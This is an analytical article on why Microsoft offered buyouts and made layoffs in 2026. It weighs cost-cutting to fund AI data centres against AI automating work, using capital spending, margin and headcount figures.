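This explains why Microsoft used buyouts as well as layoffs, but not why it wanted people to leave. A company is unlikely to budget $900 million just to give its staff more options. Coleman came closer to describing the company's own interest in October, when she wrote that the exit offer gave participating organisations "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs".

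### Faster teams

Hood gave speed as the reason for a smaller workforce. On the 29 April earnings call, she said headcount had fallen over the past year "as we focus on building high-performing teams that operate with pace and agility", according to Microsoft's transcript. In her outlook for fiscal 2027, she said the company was still changing how it operated to increase pace and agility, and "therefore" expected headcount to fall. Her "therefore" implies that smaller teams are faster, though she did not say so outright.

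Microsoft also talked about removing layers of management when it announced layoffs in 2014 and 2025. A decision that needs fewer people's approval should take less time. Nadella said on the April call that Microsoft had made 625 updates to Microsoft 365 Copilot over the past year, 50% more than before, which fits this argument.

That is weak support, though, because updates vary in size and the team behind Copilot may have grown while the company as a whole shrank. Hood also said that Microsoft was spending more on computing capacity, data and talent for research and development, any of which could have sped up the work.

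Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors on the same day that a leaner company would move more quickly while "helping to offset the substantial investments we're making", according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. Hood gave only speed as a reason when she forecast lower headcount.

### The work customers now want

In July, Coleman attributed the changes to shifts in customers' needs and in "the business models that serve them". She didn't name a business model, but Microsoft has described on its earnings calls a large change in how it charges customers.

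Microsoft has traditionally sold much of its software for a fixed fee for each person with access. It is now adding charges for usage, so customers pay more when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with several steps) do more work for them. Nadella said on the April call that every Microsoft business that charged per user would come to charge for usage as well. Microsoft made the change for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, in June and for Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in July. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers using credits under the new billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September.

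Charging for usage could plausibly change which employees Microsoft needs. A seat brings in the same fee whether or not anyone opens the software, but usage charges bring in money only if customers find worthwhile jobs for the agents. Hood said in April that charging for usage meant Microsoft had to be sure it was delivering very high value. An engineer who can get an agent working inside a bank's customer-service department is worth more to Microsoft under usage pricing than under per-seat pricing.

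Frontier Company, the unit that Coleman linked to the commercial layoffs, is meant to do this work. Nadella said on 29 July that it would place 6,000 industry and engineering experts with customers, according to Microsoft's transcript. He added that Microsoft had been testing the approach for a year, in more than 330 projects with 164 customers. The approach therefore predates the company's use of it in July to explain the layoffs.

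This is the most concrete part of Microsoft's explanation because it connects a change in revenue to particular kinds of job. But Nadella did not say in his prepared remarks how many of the 6,000 would be existing employees, so it is unclear to what extent Microsoft is reassigning people rather than replacing them.

The explanation also fits some parts of the company much better than others. Xbox revenue was 10% lower in the quarter to June than a year earlier, and Nadella described the changes there as a reset to bring back growth. Falling sales are enough to explain cuts in a games business, without any shift towards AI agents. Finance and human resources, which were reportedly included in the exit offer, do not mainly serve outside customers. Microsoft could reply that these departments have to change as the rest of the company does, but that is a much looser argument than the one for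 the commercial business.

### "The right talent in the right places"

In late October, a Microsoft spokesperson responded to the suggestion that the company wanted a much smaller workforce. The spokesperson told John that Microsoft would "never want" all 60,000 eligible employees to leave, and that it wanted "engaged talent" who would help it innovate and move quickly.

Microsoft's recent record gives this some support. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that the company had "been hiring while they have been laying people off", and the fiscal 2026 figures support his account. Between 9,000 and about 15,000 laid-off employees left after the June 2025 count, yet headcount fell by only 5,000 over the year. Excluding layoffs, roughly 4,000 to 10,000 more people must therefore have joined Microsoft than left, including any who came with acquisitions.

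Hood has also forecast that operating expenses will keep growing in fiscal 2027, by a mid to high single-digit percentage, and she listed talent among the reasons in both April and July. Microsoft could well be employing fewer people and paying more for some of them, but the forecast isn't enough to confirm this because it also includes spending on computing capacity for research.

The exit offer is a poor tool for putting the right people in the right places, because Microsoft does not choose who accepts it. The company may lose engaged engineers who have good outside offers and keep bored ones. Microsoft also moved at least 4,000 employees into new roles in the year to July, which is better evidence that it is trying to match people to work.

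The buyout is also small, as Hood acknowledged in her 28 October memo to staff. So few people are expected to accept it that Microsoft will have to rely mostly on hiring, transfers and layoffs for any reshaping it plans.

### What Coleman said about AI

In her 6 July message, Coleman wrote that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI". She added that AI was changing how people worked and that some everyday tasks "can now be automated".

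These two statements are compatible only because the first is narrow. If ten people each spend a tenth of their week writing reports that software can now write, automating the reports frees up one person's worth of work. The company could then cut one job and divide that person's other tasks among the remaining nine. Coleman's sentence would still be true because no AI system would have taken over the role, even though automation had made the cut possible. She didn't say this had happened at Microsoft, but her wording doesn't rule it out.

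It also does not rule out a financial link between AI spending and the job cuts. Coleman opened the message by saying that Microsoft was focusing its "people, investments, and energy" on its priorities. A company could cut a job that AI cannot do, spend the salary on data centres, and still truthfully say that AI had not replaced anyone.

The denial also applies only to the roughly 4,800 jobs Microsoft cut that day, not to the people who had just retired or to anyone who takes the exit offer. Colleagues may have absorbed the retirees' work, with or without the help of AI.

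Still, Coleman deserves some credit for raising automation at all. After the denial, she told staff that they would all need to keep learning new skills as the work changed, which a company trying to hide any role for AI could have left out.

Millward noted that her October memo did not mention AI, and Tech Times UK pointed out that it did not cite AI investment as a reason for the exit offer. Coleman may have left AI out because Microsoft was not eliminating anyone's job that day and so had less need to say what would replace lost jobs. But the memo did not deny that AI was a factor. It referred to "changing needs", and in July Coleman had attributed the company's need to change to the way technology was "built, deployed, and used". If she meant the same changes in October, AI was part of the reason for the exit offer even though she did not mention it.

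### Whether the headcount statements agree

In April, Hood forecast that Microsoft's total headcount would fall in fiscal 2027. In October, the spokesperson told John that the exit offer was not meant to reduce the workforce significantly. Both statements can be true, because the spokesperson was describing only the purpose of that programme.

Hood's forecast does not depend on the retirement offer. She made it six days after Microsoft announced the offer and almost ten weeks before the July layoffs. The offer and the July layoffs account for most of the 10,000 to 11,000 departures that could result from the year's buyouts and layoffs.

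Hiring could offset much of this. If arrivals exceed other departures by 4,000 to 10,000, as they did in fiscal 2026, headcount in June 2027 could be from about 7,000 lower to slightly higher than a year before. This estimate is rough, since Microsoft may hire at a different rate and some people who take the exit offer would have resigned anyway. But most of the range is a fall of 3% or less, which would confirm Hood's forecast and still be consistent with the spokesperson's statement.

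The statements are harder to reconcile if the October one is taken to mean that Microsoft isn't trying to shrink at all. Hood presented lower headcount as a result of the way Microsoft wanted to operate, not as an accident of timing or a side effect of cuts at Xbox. CFO Dive understood her to mean that the workforce would shrink further after the fall she had just reported. Coleman's July warning of similar changes elsewhere in the business also suggests a smaller workforce, since the changes she was announcing included layoffs.

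Hood's position may have softened since April. In her prepared outlook on 29 July, she repeated her forecasts of double-digit growth in revenue and operating income and kept the same range for operating expenses, but she neither repeated nor withdrew her headcount forecast. She may have thought repeating it was unnecessary three weeks after announcing 4,800 layoffs, or she may have wanted more room to hire.

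The October statement is therefore believable as a description of the exit offer, but it is a poor guide to Microsoft's plans for its whole workforce. The company may refill the vacated jobs, in the same teams or elsewhere. If it leaves most of them empty and lays off more people in 2027, the exit offer will have been a small part of a larger reduction, even if Microsoft did not intend it as one.

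## The view that staff costs are being cut to pay for AI

Analysts and reporters have concluded that Microsoft is cutting payroll to pay for data centres, but the company has not said so to staff or investors. In a report published the day Microsoft announced the exit offer, the investment bank KeyBanc attributed the offer to an effort to preserve margins as AI infrastructure costs rise, Millward reported. Wagner and Ford had already written in April that Microsoft and Meta were trimming their workforces to streamline operations and offset heavy spending on AI. In *Rule of 70*, McCann (2026) suggested that short-term savings from the retirement offer could fund Microsoft's AI ambitions.

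McCann's claim is about cash for building data centres, while KeyBanc's is about profit. The savings from the buyouts and layoffs are far too small to support McCann's claim but large enough to make KeyBanc's plausible. *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the company as trying to control labour costs while avoiding layoffs, which is consistent with either claim.

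Some economists argue more broadly that the exit offer is part of a shift at big technology companies towards fewer workers and more equipment, according to John. This could be true even if Microsoft used none of its savings on salaries to buy equipment. Azure, Microsoft's fastest-growing large business, rents out computing power and can't grow without more chips and buildings. Its revenue rose 41% in fiscal 2026 and passed $100 billion. Microsoft's cash capital spending per employee rose from about $283,000 to about $520,000 in the same year.

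Almost all of that increase came from growth in equipment. If headcount had stayed at 228,000, the figure would still have reached $508,000. Phillips, the Seattle University economist, also told John that he did not see the buyout offer as a plan for major downsizing.

### Which spending figure is which

News reports in 2026 gave several different totals for Microsoft's capital spending. They cover two different years and count leases in different ways.

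| Amount | Period | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115.9bn | Fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) | Cash paid for property and equipment | Actual |
| $145.3bn | Fiscal 2026 | Capital expenditure, including finance leases | Actual |
| $190bn | Calendar 2026 | Capital expenditure, including finance leases | April forecast |
| $175bn | Calendar 2026 | The same, but fewer leases qualify | July forecast |
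| $170bn | Calendar 2026 | As in July | October forecast |

The $145.3 billion is the sum of four quarters of capital expenditure. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm, put spending at $34.9 billion in the quarter to September 2025. AllMind's *Microsoft is reportedly offering voluntary buyouts to up to 7 percent* reports $37.5 billion for the next quarter, and Hood gave $31.9 billion and $41 billion for the two after that. The total is $29.4 billion higher than the cash figure, mainly because of finance leases.

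Even the cash figure was 79% higher than in fiscal 2025. It came to 35% of revenue, up from 23%.

The forecasts cover calendar 2026, which overlaps fiscal 2026 by six months, so adding them to the fiscal 2026 figures would count those months twice. Hood's April forecast of $190 billion included about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Microsoft's transcript. About an eighth of the planned spending would therefore buy no extra capacity.

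Hood lowered the forecast to $175 billion in July without cutting any construction. The forecast fell because Microsoft had decided to assume that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's assumed life instead of all of it, so accounting rules are more likely to treat it as ordinary rent, known as an operating lease. Microsoft does not include operating leases in capital expenditure, though it still has to pay the rent. Hood said the company's spending plans were otherwise unchanged, according to Microsoft's July transcript.

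The October forecast of $170 billion seems to reflect delayed spending. Hood said that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She expected spending to pick up in the first half of 2027 as that capacity arrived, according to AlphaSense's summary of the call, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

Spending has grown enormously on any definition, but mixing these definitions can exaggerate the growth. *Microsoft is making room for machines* (Azhar, 2026) compares the $170 billion with $23 billion five years earlier. The $23 billion is close to the cash figures that HCAMag lists for fiscal 2021 and 2022, which leave out finance leases, so it is probably not the same measure as the $170 billion.

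### Margins, cash flow and the share price

The build-out has made Microsoft's cloud business less profitable per dollar of sales. Its cloud gross margin, the share of cloud revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 68% in the quarter to September 2025, according to VectorShift. It fell to 66% in the March 2026 quarter and 65% in the June quarter. Hood attributed the decline to investment in AI infrastructure, heavier use of AI products and Azure's growing share of sales. On June-quarter cloud revenue of $59.3 billion, the three-point drop equals about $1.8 billion in gross profit. The margin recovered to 66% in the September quarter, but Microsoft expects about 65% for the December quarter.

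Depreciation will add to this pressure, because Microsoft is buying more equipment that wears out quickly. About half of its capital expenditure in the September 2025 quarter went on short-lived assets, mostly processors. The share rose to about two-thirds in the next three quarters and about 75% in the September 2026 quarter, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

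Those shares imply that Microsoft spent about $91 billion on short-lived assets in fiscal 2026. Spread over six years, the longest life it generally assumes for computer equipment, that comes to about $15 billion of depreciation a year. Some of the new equipment replaces older machines, so the net increase will be smaller. But the estimate leaves out buildings, and a shorter life would raise the yearly charge.

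Microsoft's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for property and equipment, has also fallen. It was $19.6 billion in the June 2026 quarter. Hood's growth rates imply it was about $25.5 billion a year earlier, so it fell about 23% even though cash from operations rose 30%. It fell again to $18.6 billion in the September quarter.

Microsoft's shares reached an all-time high in October 2025, according to Tech Brew (2026), then fell nearly 23% in the first half of 2026, their worst first half since 2022. On the April earnings call, six days after Microsoft announced the retirement offer, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Hood that investors were nervous because capital expenditure was growing so much faster than revenue.

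Besides the worry about spending, Soni mentioned weak demand for Xbox consoles and the threat that AI tools pose to Microsoft's own software business. The fall in the shares is good evidence that Microsoft's executives were under pressure to show returns, but much weaker evidence that they responded by cutting payroll.

Microsoft also had other sources of cash. It paid shareholders more than $43 billion in dividends and share repurchases in fiscal 2026, and as of October it had not borrowed in the debt markets to fund its build-out, according to AlphaSense. Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive throughout fiscal 2027. If Microsoft had needed more cash to keep building, it would probably have reduced its share repurchases or borrowed before cutting staff costs.

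### What the departures save

Microsoft does not publish the average cost of an employee, so any estimate of the savings has to assume one. The table below uses $200,000 to $400,000 a year per employee for salary, bonus, stock, benefits and payroll taxes.

An outside estimate for Oracle, the business-software company, falls within that range. Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs in March, and the investment bank TD Cowen had estimated in January that the cuts would free up $8 billion to $10 billion for data centres, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. If TD Cowen meant a yearly saving from the same number of jobs, it works out to about $267,000 to $333,000 per job.

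| Departures | People | Yearly saving | Share of capital expenditure ($145.3bn) | Share of operating expenses (about $74bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement offer | 2,600–3,000 | $0.5bn–$1.2bn | 0.4%–0.8% | 0.7%–1.6% |
| Retirement offer and July layoffs | 7,400–7,800 | $1.5bn–$3.1bn | 1.0%–2.1% | 2.0%–4.2% |
| Both, plus 3,000 people taking the exit offer | 10,400–10,800 | $2.1bn–$4.3bn | 1.4%–3.0% | 2.8%–5.8% |

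The $74 billion is a yearly rate based on the two latest quarters. Microsoft's reported margins imply operating expenses of about $20 billion in the June quarter and $17 billion in the September quarter.

The retirements and July layoffs together save at most about $3.1 billion a year, enough to cover eight days of capital expenditure at the fiscal 2026 rate. Late deliveries appear to have reduced the 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion between July and October, more than those departures would save in a year.

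Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment rose by $51.3 billion between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. To cover that increase from payroll alone, the company would have needed about 128,000 fewer employees, more than half its workforce, assuming each cost $400,000.

Even this estimate of the savings is probably too high. Microsoft will refill some of the jobs, and employees in India, who can take the exit offer, are likely to cost well under $200,000. Some of the savings would also reduce cost of revenue rather than operating expenses. In the first year, the one-off cost of the retirement offer, which Microsoft expected to be about $900 million, would offset most or all of the savings from the retirements.

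The figures also do not account for hiring elsewhere in the company. Headcount fell by a net 5,000 in fiscal 2026, which would save between $1 billion and $2 billion a year on the same assumptions.

### Why a small saving could still matter

For KeyBanc's argument, it makes more sense to compare the savings with yearly depreciation than with capital expenditure, because a salary that Microsoft stops paying raises profit every year the job stays empty. Savings of $1.5 billion to $3.1 billion a year would offset about a tenth to a fifth of the roughly $15 billion that the short-lived equipment bought in fiscal 2026 will add to each year's costs.

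The effect on margins is larger than it appears from the spending comparison. Microsoft's revenue was $331 billion in fiscal 2026, so one percentage point of operating margin equals $3.3 billion. The savings from the retirees and the July layoffs equal between about half a point and just under one point. Hood forecast in July that the operating margin would fall by less than a point in fiscal 2027. If her forecast included those savings, the expected fall without them might have been close to two points.

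The September 2026 quarter shows how this can work. Microsoft's overall gross margin slipped from 69% to 68% over the year, but its operating margin rose from about 49% to about 50% because operating expenses grew only 6% while revenue grew 19%. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release gives operating income of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion. If operating expenses had grown as fast as revenue, they would have been about $2.1 billion higher, and the operating margin would have fallen to about 47.5%.

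The departures can explain only part of that $2.1 billion, because savings of $1.5 billion to $3.1 billion a year are about $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion a quarter. The actual savings that quarter were probably lower, because some of the people Microsoft laid off in July may have stayed on the payroll for part of it. The rest of the $2.1 billion must have come from other costs growing more slowly than sales, which is common at software companies when revenue is rising quickly.

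Azhar rejects the idea that Microsoft is cutting staff to pay for data centres, pointing out that the company has the highest margins in its history. This is a strong objection to the claim that Microsoft could not otherwise afford to build, but a weaker one to KeyBanc's reading, since the high margins partly result from holding down operating expenses. A company can act to protect its margins before they fall, particularly when its chief financial officer has told investors to expect a decline.

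### Operating expenses kept rising

Microsoft's operating expenses rose 10% in the June 2026 quarter, although headcount was 2% lower than a year before. Expenses might be expected to fall if the company were simply moving money from its running costs to data centres. Hood attributed the increase to talent, data and computing capacity for research and development.

One-off costs pushed the June quarter's 10% growth somewhat above the underlying trend. They included the charge for the retirement offer, as well as severance and write-downs at Xbox. Growth then slowed to 6% in the September quarter, below the 7% to 8% that Hood had forecast. But Microsoft expects 9% in the December quarter, so two rounds of departures have not yet produced a lasting slowdown.

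These figures count against a general cost-cutting drive, but they are compatible with a narrower argument, that payroll and AI compete for the same operating budget. Some of the computing power that Microsoft uses for AI research is an operating expense. If the company wants to keep growth in operating expenses to a mid to high single-digit percentage, as Hood has forecast, spending more on research computing leaves less for everything else, including salaries. Cutting one job could then free money for more computing, or for a specialist who costs more than the person who left. The sums in this version are also much closer in size. Operating expenses rose by about $1.8 billion in the June quarter from a year earlier, and the departures could save up to $0.8 billion a quarter.

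Microsoft has published nothing that confirms it makes the trade-off this way. It does not report how much of its operating expenses goes to pay and how much to computing, and its forecast may simply reflect what managers asked for. Figures for both over several years would be the best test of this explanation.

### Cuts at Meta, Amazon and Google

Herrera reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected their combined capital expenditure to exceed $700 billion in 2026. All four have also tried to reduce staff in at least part of their business, though they have used different methods and given different reasons.

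Google's approach is the closest to Microsoft's. UC Today (2026) reports that Google has offered voluntary exits in particular divisions, including search, advertising and commerce, and suggests that the cost of AI investment is probably driving such schemes across the industry. Moran, a lawyer whose firm represents large companies, told Fortune that buyouts were becoming more popular because AI and financial pressure had both led businesses to decide they needed fewer employees.

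Amazon announced a total of 30,000 layoffs in October 2025 and January 2026, according to Moneywise (2026). Beth Galetti, a senior vice-president, told staff that the aim was a leaner organisation with fewer layers. Microsoft has given much the same reason for its own layoffs.

Meta itself linked job cuts to investment when its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in April that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making". Meta planned to cut about 8,000 jobs and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Its finances were also under more strain than Microsoft's. By October it expected capital expenditure of as much as $145 billion in 2026, and its quarterly free cash flow had turned negative.

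Meta's statement shows that a company may cut staff to offset investment even when the savings are comparatively small, though it is not evidence of Microsoft's motives. At $200,000 to $400,000 per job, Meta would save $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion a year by cutting or not filling 14,000 jobs, or about 2% to 4% of its planned capital expenditure. The equivalent figure for Microsoft's retirees and July layoffs is 1% to 2%.

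## The view that AI is replacing the work

Some journalists and analysts think Microsoft needs fewer people because AI now does some of the work. Four days after the April announcement, Small (2026) wrote in *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement* that the company claimed smaller teams could get more done with AI tools. In *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive*, Edwards (2025) interpreted the July 2025 layoffs as a shift towards "a leaner, more automated organization", but noted that Microsoft had not directly blamed AI. After the October exit offer, Millward wrote that Microsoft had shown it could do more with the same number of employees or fewer, and cited KeyBanc's figures for revenue per employee.

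Microsoft has not made this argument about its own cuts. Small's article quotes nobody at the company, and when Hood forecast a lower headcount two days later, she gave speed as her only reason. In July, Coleman denied that AI was replacing the eliminated roles, but she conceded that some everyday tasks can now be automated. A serious case that AI is replacing the work can start from that concession.

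Microsoft employs roughly 100,000 software engineers, according to The Information. If they spend a third of their week writing code and AI writes 30% of that code, it would save up to a tenth of their time, or the work of 10,000 engineers. About the same number of people may leave Microsoft through the year's two buyouts and the July layoffs. AI could save this much work without taking over anyone's whole job, so the argument is compatible with Coleman's denial.

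### How much of Microsoft's code AI writes

The 30% figure comes from Nadella, who said at a Meta developer conference in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories was probably written by software. The Express Tribune's *AI now writes up to 30% of Microsoft’s code* applied the figure to the company's software projects in general, though Nadella referred to "some of our projects".

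He was probably talking about recent code, because much of Windows and Office is older than the AI tools. In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then chief commercial officer, told staff that AI generated 35% of new code, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Executive Says Using AI Has Saved $500 Million in Productivity Costs*. Neither man is reported to have explained how Microsoft counts AI-generated lines that engineers then rewrite, so the two figures don't establish that the share rose between April and July.

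Microsoft does not seem to have given a newer company-wide figure. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* (2026), about an interview with him, still used "up to 30%", though the true share is very likely higher by now. In November 2026, Nadella told the software podcast The Pragmatic Engineer that engineers used to put in code but now put in requirements and design documents, from which models produce the code, according to an edited Chinese transcript, 虎嗅网's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026). He also said that the traditional code editor "kind of faded away" within about six months of the arrival of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*. A Microsoft engineer put it more bluntly in September, as quoted in the headline of Hale (2026), *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing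 code is absolutely over'*.

Nadella also told investors in July that one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a piece of software) on GitHub now involved an agent. That figure covers all 225 million GitHub users, so it does not measure agent use inside Microsoft.

Even an up-to-date figure for the share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of how many engineers Microsoft can do without, because people still have to build and run the systems that check the code. In the same podcast, Nadella said that the cheaper it becomes to generate code, the more expensive it becomes to check it. He described teams that have one family of AI models review another's work, because a model may miss its own mistakes. These teams also use records from live products to test whether a fix has worked.

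His example was the Windows team, which is under heavy pressure to fix security flaws and is setting up a process that goes from recording a crash to generating a patch. The patch still has to go through the existing system for building and testing Windows, and according to 虎嗅网, Nadella described this as harder than getting AI to write the code. If checking and integrating AI's code takes half the time saved by not writing it, the 10,000 engineers in the earlier example become 5,000.

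### What Microsoft does with the time it saves

A team that works faster can do the same work with fewer people or take on more work. ARY News' *Microsoft executive reveals AI changes in software engineering* (2026) summarises a post on X in which Charles Lamanna, who runs Copilot and Microsoft's AI agents, described taking on more work. He said AI had freed enough time for his engineers to build many more features, but he told them to build the same number as before and spend the rest of their time on reliability, performance and security.

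Lamanna said that one result was a considerable fall in support requests for Power Automate, a Microsoft tool that handles routine office tasks. If so, the time AI saves in engineering may reduce the work of people in customer support, who never used the coding tools. A manager can also later decide to use the saved time differently. Less than three months after that report, Copilot was reportedly among the teams that received the exit offer.

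AI also makes work for engineers. ARY News mentions reports that Microsoft is struggling to fix security flaws as fast as AI finds them. According to Nadella, so many coding agents now use GitHub that it has had to rework its storage and its protocol for moving code.

The best evidence that AI is doing work people used to do at Microsoft comes from customer service. Althoff told staff that AI had saved more than $500 million in the company's call centres over the previous year, according to a person familiar with his remarks cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025). $500 million would cover the annual cost of 10,000 call-centre workers at $50,000 each, or 5,000 at $100,000 each.

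Bloomberg does not report how Microsoft calculated the saving. It could include shorter calls or work that outside contractors would otherwise have done, and replacing contractors would not reduce Microsoft's headcount. The saving also came at least nine months before the first buyout.

Althoff also said that Copilot helped salespeople bring in 9% more revenue by finding more leads and closing deals faster, and that using AI to handle communication with smaller customers was generating tens of millions of dollars, Entrepreneur reported. Using AI to communicate with customers sounds much more like replacement, since higher revenue per salesperson is normally a reason to keep salespeople or hire more.

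### Revenue per employee

Microsoft's revenue per employee has risen every year since fiscal 2022, by more each year. The fiscal 2026 row uses annual-report figures reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rose 18% as Fiscal 2026 Workforce Fell by 5,000* (2026). Headcount is as of 30 June.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Headcount | Revenue per employee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $168.1bn | 181,000 | $0.93m | – |
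| 2022 | $198.3bn | 221,000 | $0.90m | −3% |
| 2023 | $211.9bn | 221,000 | $0.96m | +7% |
| 2024 | $245.1bn | 228,000 | $1.08m | +12% |
| 2025 | $281.7bn | 228,000 | $1.24m | +15% |
| 2026 | $331.8bn | 223,000 | $1.49m | +20% |

Millward reports KeyBanc's figures for revenue per employee as $1.5 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.1 million the year before. The fiscal 2026 figure is right, but the earlier one is too low. At $1.1 million each, Microsoft's 228,000 employees would have brought in about $251 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly $31 billion less than its actual revenue. Revenue per employee therefore rose 20%, not the 36% that the reported figures imply. The $1.1 million figure matches fiscal 2024, so KeyBanc or Millward may have compared figures two years apart.

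A 20% rise in revenue per employee in one year is still large, but very little of it came from having fewer employees. If headcount had stayed at 228,000, the figure would still have reached $1.46 million.

Most of the extra revenue came from renting out computers. Azure accounted for at least $29 billion of the company's increase of about $50 billion in fiscal 2026, and its customers want more computing power than Microsoft can supply. When engineers got extra capacity running in the June quarter, it was "quickly monetized", Hood said on the July call, according to Microsoft's transcript. A new data centre can therefore add a lot of revenue and few employees, whether or not Microsoft's staff use AI tools.

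Price increases also raise revenue without requiring more staff. Revenue from Microsoft 365 for consumers grew 24% in the June quarter, while the number of subscriptions grew only 7%. Hood attributed the growth mainly to higher revenue per user, and mentioned the previous year's price increase in her forecast.

Supporters of the automation view could answer that profit is a better test than revenue, because it is what remains after Microsoft has paid the running costs of its data centres. Operating income per employee rose even faster, from about $560,000 to about $700,000. But profit includes the return on equipment as well as on labour, and Microsoft has yet to record most of the cost of its recently bought chips as depreciation. A landlord with one caretaker may double profit per employee by buying a second block of flats, even though the caretaker then has more work to do.

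Another possibility is that some employees had too little work. Tsai (2026), in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue*, quotes an anonymous commenter who described resigning from Microsoft in June after eight years. The commenter said that repeated reorganisations had left them with work that did not suit their skills, and that they did very little in their last six months. One anonymous comment can't show how common this was, but when someone with almost nothing to do leaves, output per person rises even without AI.

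### Who was asked to leave

If AI had taken over particular tasks, Microsoft would have most reason to cut the people who did those tasks. But it based eligibility for the retirement offer on age, length of service and level, regardless of the work people did, except that it excluded employees on sales incentive plans.

The offer also excluded nearly all junior staff, since someone who joined at 22 needed 24 years' service to qualify. AI appears to threaten junior programmers' jobs most. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026), a long blog post on the future of software work, reports that labour statistics examined in July showed a steep fall in the market for junior programmers and growth in the market for senior ones. If Microsoft had wanted to remove the programmers AI could most easily replace, it would have started with junior staff.

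The automation view could still be right if AI made it easier to manage without the people who retired, whatever work they had done. Microsoft could have chosen the rule of 70 because it was simple and legally safe, and counted on AI to help the remaining staff absorb the work. In that case, the eligibility rule is not evidence for or against the view.

The July layoffs fit this view a little better in one respect, because they fell partly on the commercial business, where Althoff had said a year earlier that AI was taking over contact with smaller customers. Nadella has since described how several kinds of staff traditionally served a customer in turn, from the salesperson to technical support, and said they should now go through the same mentoring programme as software engineers. He added that LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had merged some roles into one called "full-stack builder". If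 one person with AI tools can do what used to be three people's jobs, Microsoft may need fewer people for each customer. But Nadella also said that engineering jobs that involve working directly with customers are among the fastest-growing technical jobs, at Microsoft and elsewhere.

The other large group of layoffs was at Xbox, where sales were falling. On the podcast, Nadella mentioned only one use of AI at Xbox, sorting through large amounts of player feedback, which is very different from making games.

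The October exit offer covered teams that build Copilot and, reportedly, tools for AI developers. These employees probably use AI more than most of their colleagues, so Microsoft may have made the offer where AI had saved the most time. But they are also among the people Microsoft most needs to sell more AI. Nadella told the podcast that the mix of people in a team had changed, and that pay was rising very fast for systems engineers, infrastructure specialists and researchers who train models. If Microsoft had less work for people in general, it would not have to bid up pay for these specialists. It seems instead to want fewer of some kinds of engineer and more of others.

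The forecast take-up of under 5% is also evidence against this view. If AI had made a tenth of the work in those teams unnecessary, a voluntary buyout would be a slow and unreliable way to reduce staff.

### Jobs that Microsoft never fills

The evidence so far concerns whether AI explains who left. AI could also reduce headcount without anyone being pushed out, if managers hire fewer graduates or stop replacing people who resign. The view is most plausible in this form, but also much harder to check.

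Microsoft's research and development staff fell from 80,000 in June 2025 to about 77,000 a year later, which was about 4,000 below their 2024 high, according to EconoTimes. They made up 35% of the workforce in 2025 but about 60% of the fall in headcount over the following year. The fall happened before anyone left under the retirement offer. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI were reducing the need for programmers.

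However, layoffs may explain the whole fall. Most of the 2025 layoffs took effect between the two counts, and the July round included Xbox, whose game developers probably count as research and development staff. The figures are also rounded to the nearest thousand, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 4,000. Microsoft does not publish how many programmers it hires each year, or at what level.

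Evidence from the wider job market can fill only some of that gap. Besides the fall in junior programming jobs, Seldo reports finding in March that companies were substituting computing power for labour at record rates. Both findings describe many employers taken together. They make it more likely that Microsoft is hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but they would look the same if Microsoft were an exception. Junior hiring could also have fallen because companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are now taking on fewer graduates.

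On the podcast, Nadella called the industry's cuts to graduate and junior hiring a short-term effect of a transition in which companies are rearranging their teams. He has a reason to be reassuring, since Microsoft needs people to keep training as programmers. Seldo's own forecast gives some support to both sides. Seldo assumes that AI agents, which are now very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing and running it, will eventually do all of those things. Seldo also assumes there is no limit to how much software the world could use, so cheaper software would lead to much more of it and plenty of work for people who can decide what to build. If only the first assumption is right, Microsoft will need far fewer engineers.

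### Whether AI is an excuse

Critics of technology layoffs often make a different charge, that companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. This is sometimes called "AI washing". Executives have a motive to do it because hiring too many people or failing to sell a product reflects badly on management, while a company that needs fewer people because of AI sounds efficient and modern, and investors may reward it.

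Microsoft fits this charge poorly, because in July it denied that AI was replacing workers instead of using that as an excuse. Journalists made the connection themselves. Edwards, for example, put Nadella's 30% figure next to the July 2025 layoffs, in an article that Fortune drafted partly with generative AI. There is also little sign that investors rewarded Microsoft. According to Small, its shares fell nearly 4% on the day employees learned of the retirement offer, though there may well have been other reasons for the drop.

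A broader version of the charge fits better. Microsoft sells AI tools to other companies, so every claim about how much time they save its own staff is also an advertisement. Coleman came close to acknowledging this in July, when she told staff that Microsoft could not help customers through the change "unless we're doing it ourselves". Nadella's 30% and Althoff's $500 million therefore deserve the same caution as any seller's figures. So does the forecast, attributed to the head of Microsoft AI in a May 2026 Fortune headline, that AI will automate all white-collar work within 18 months.

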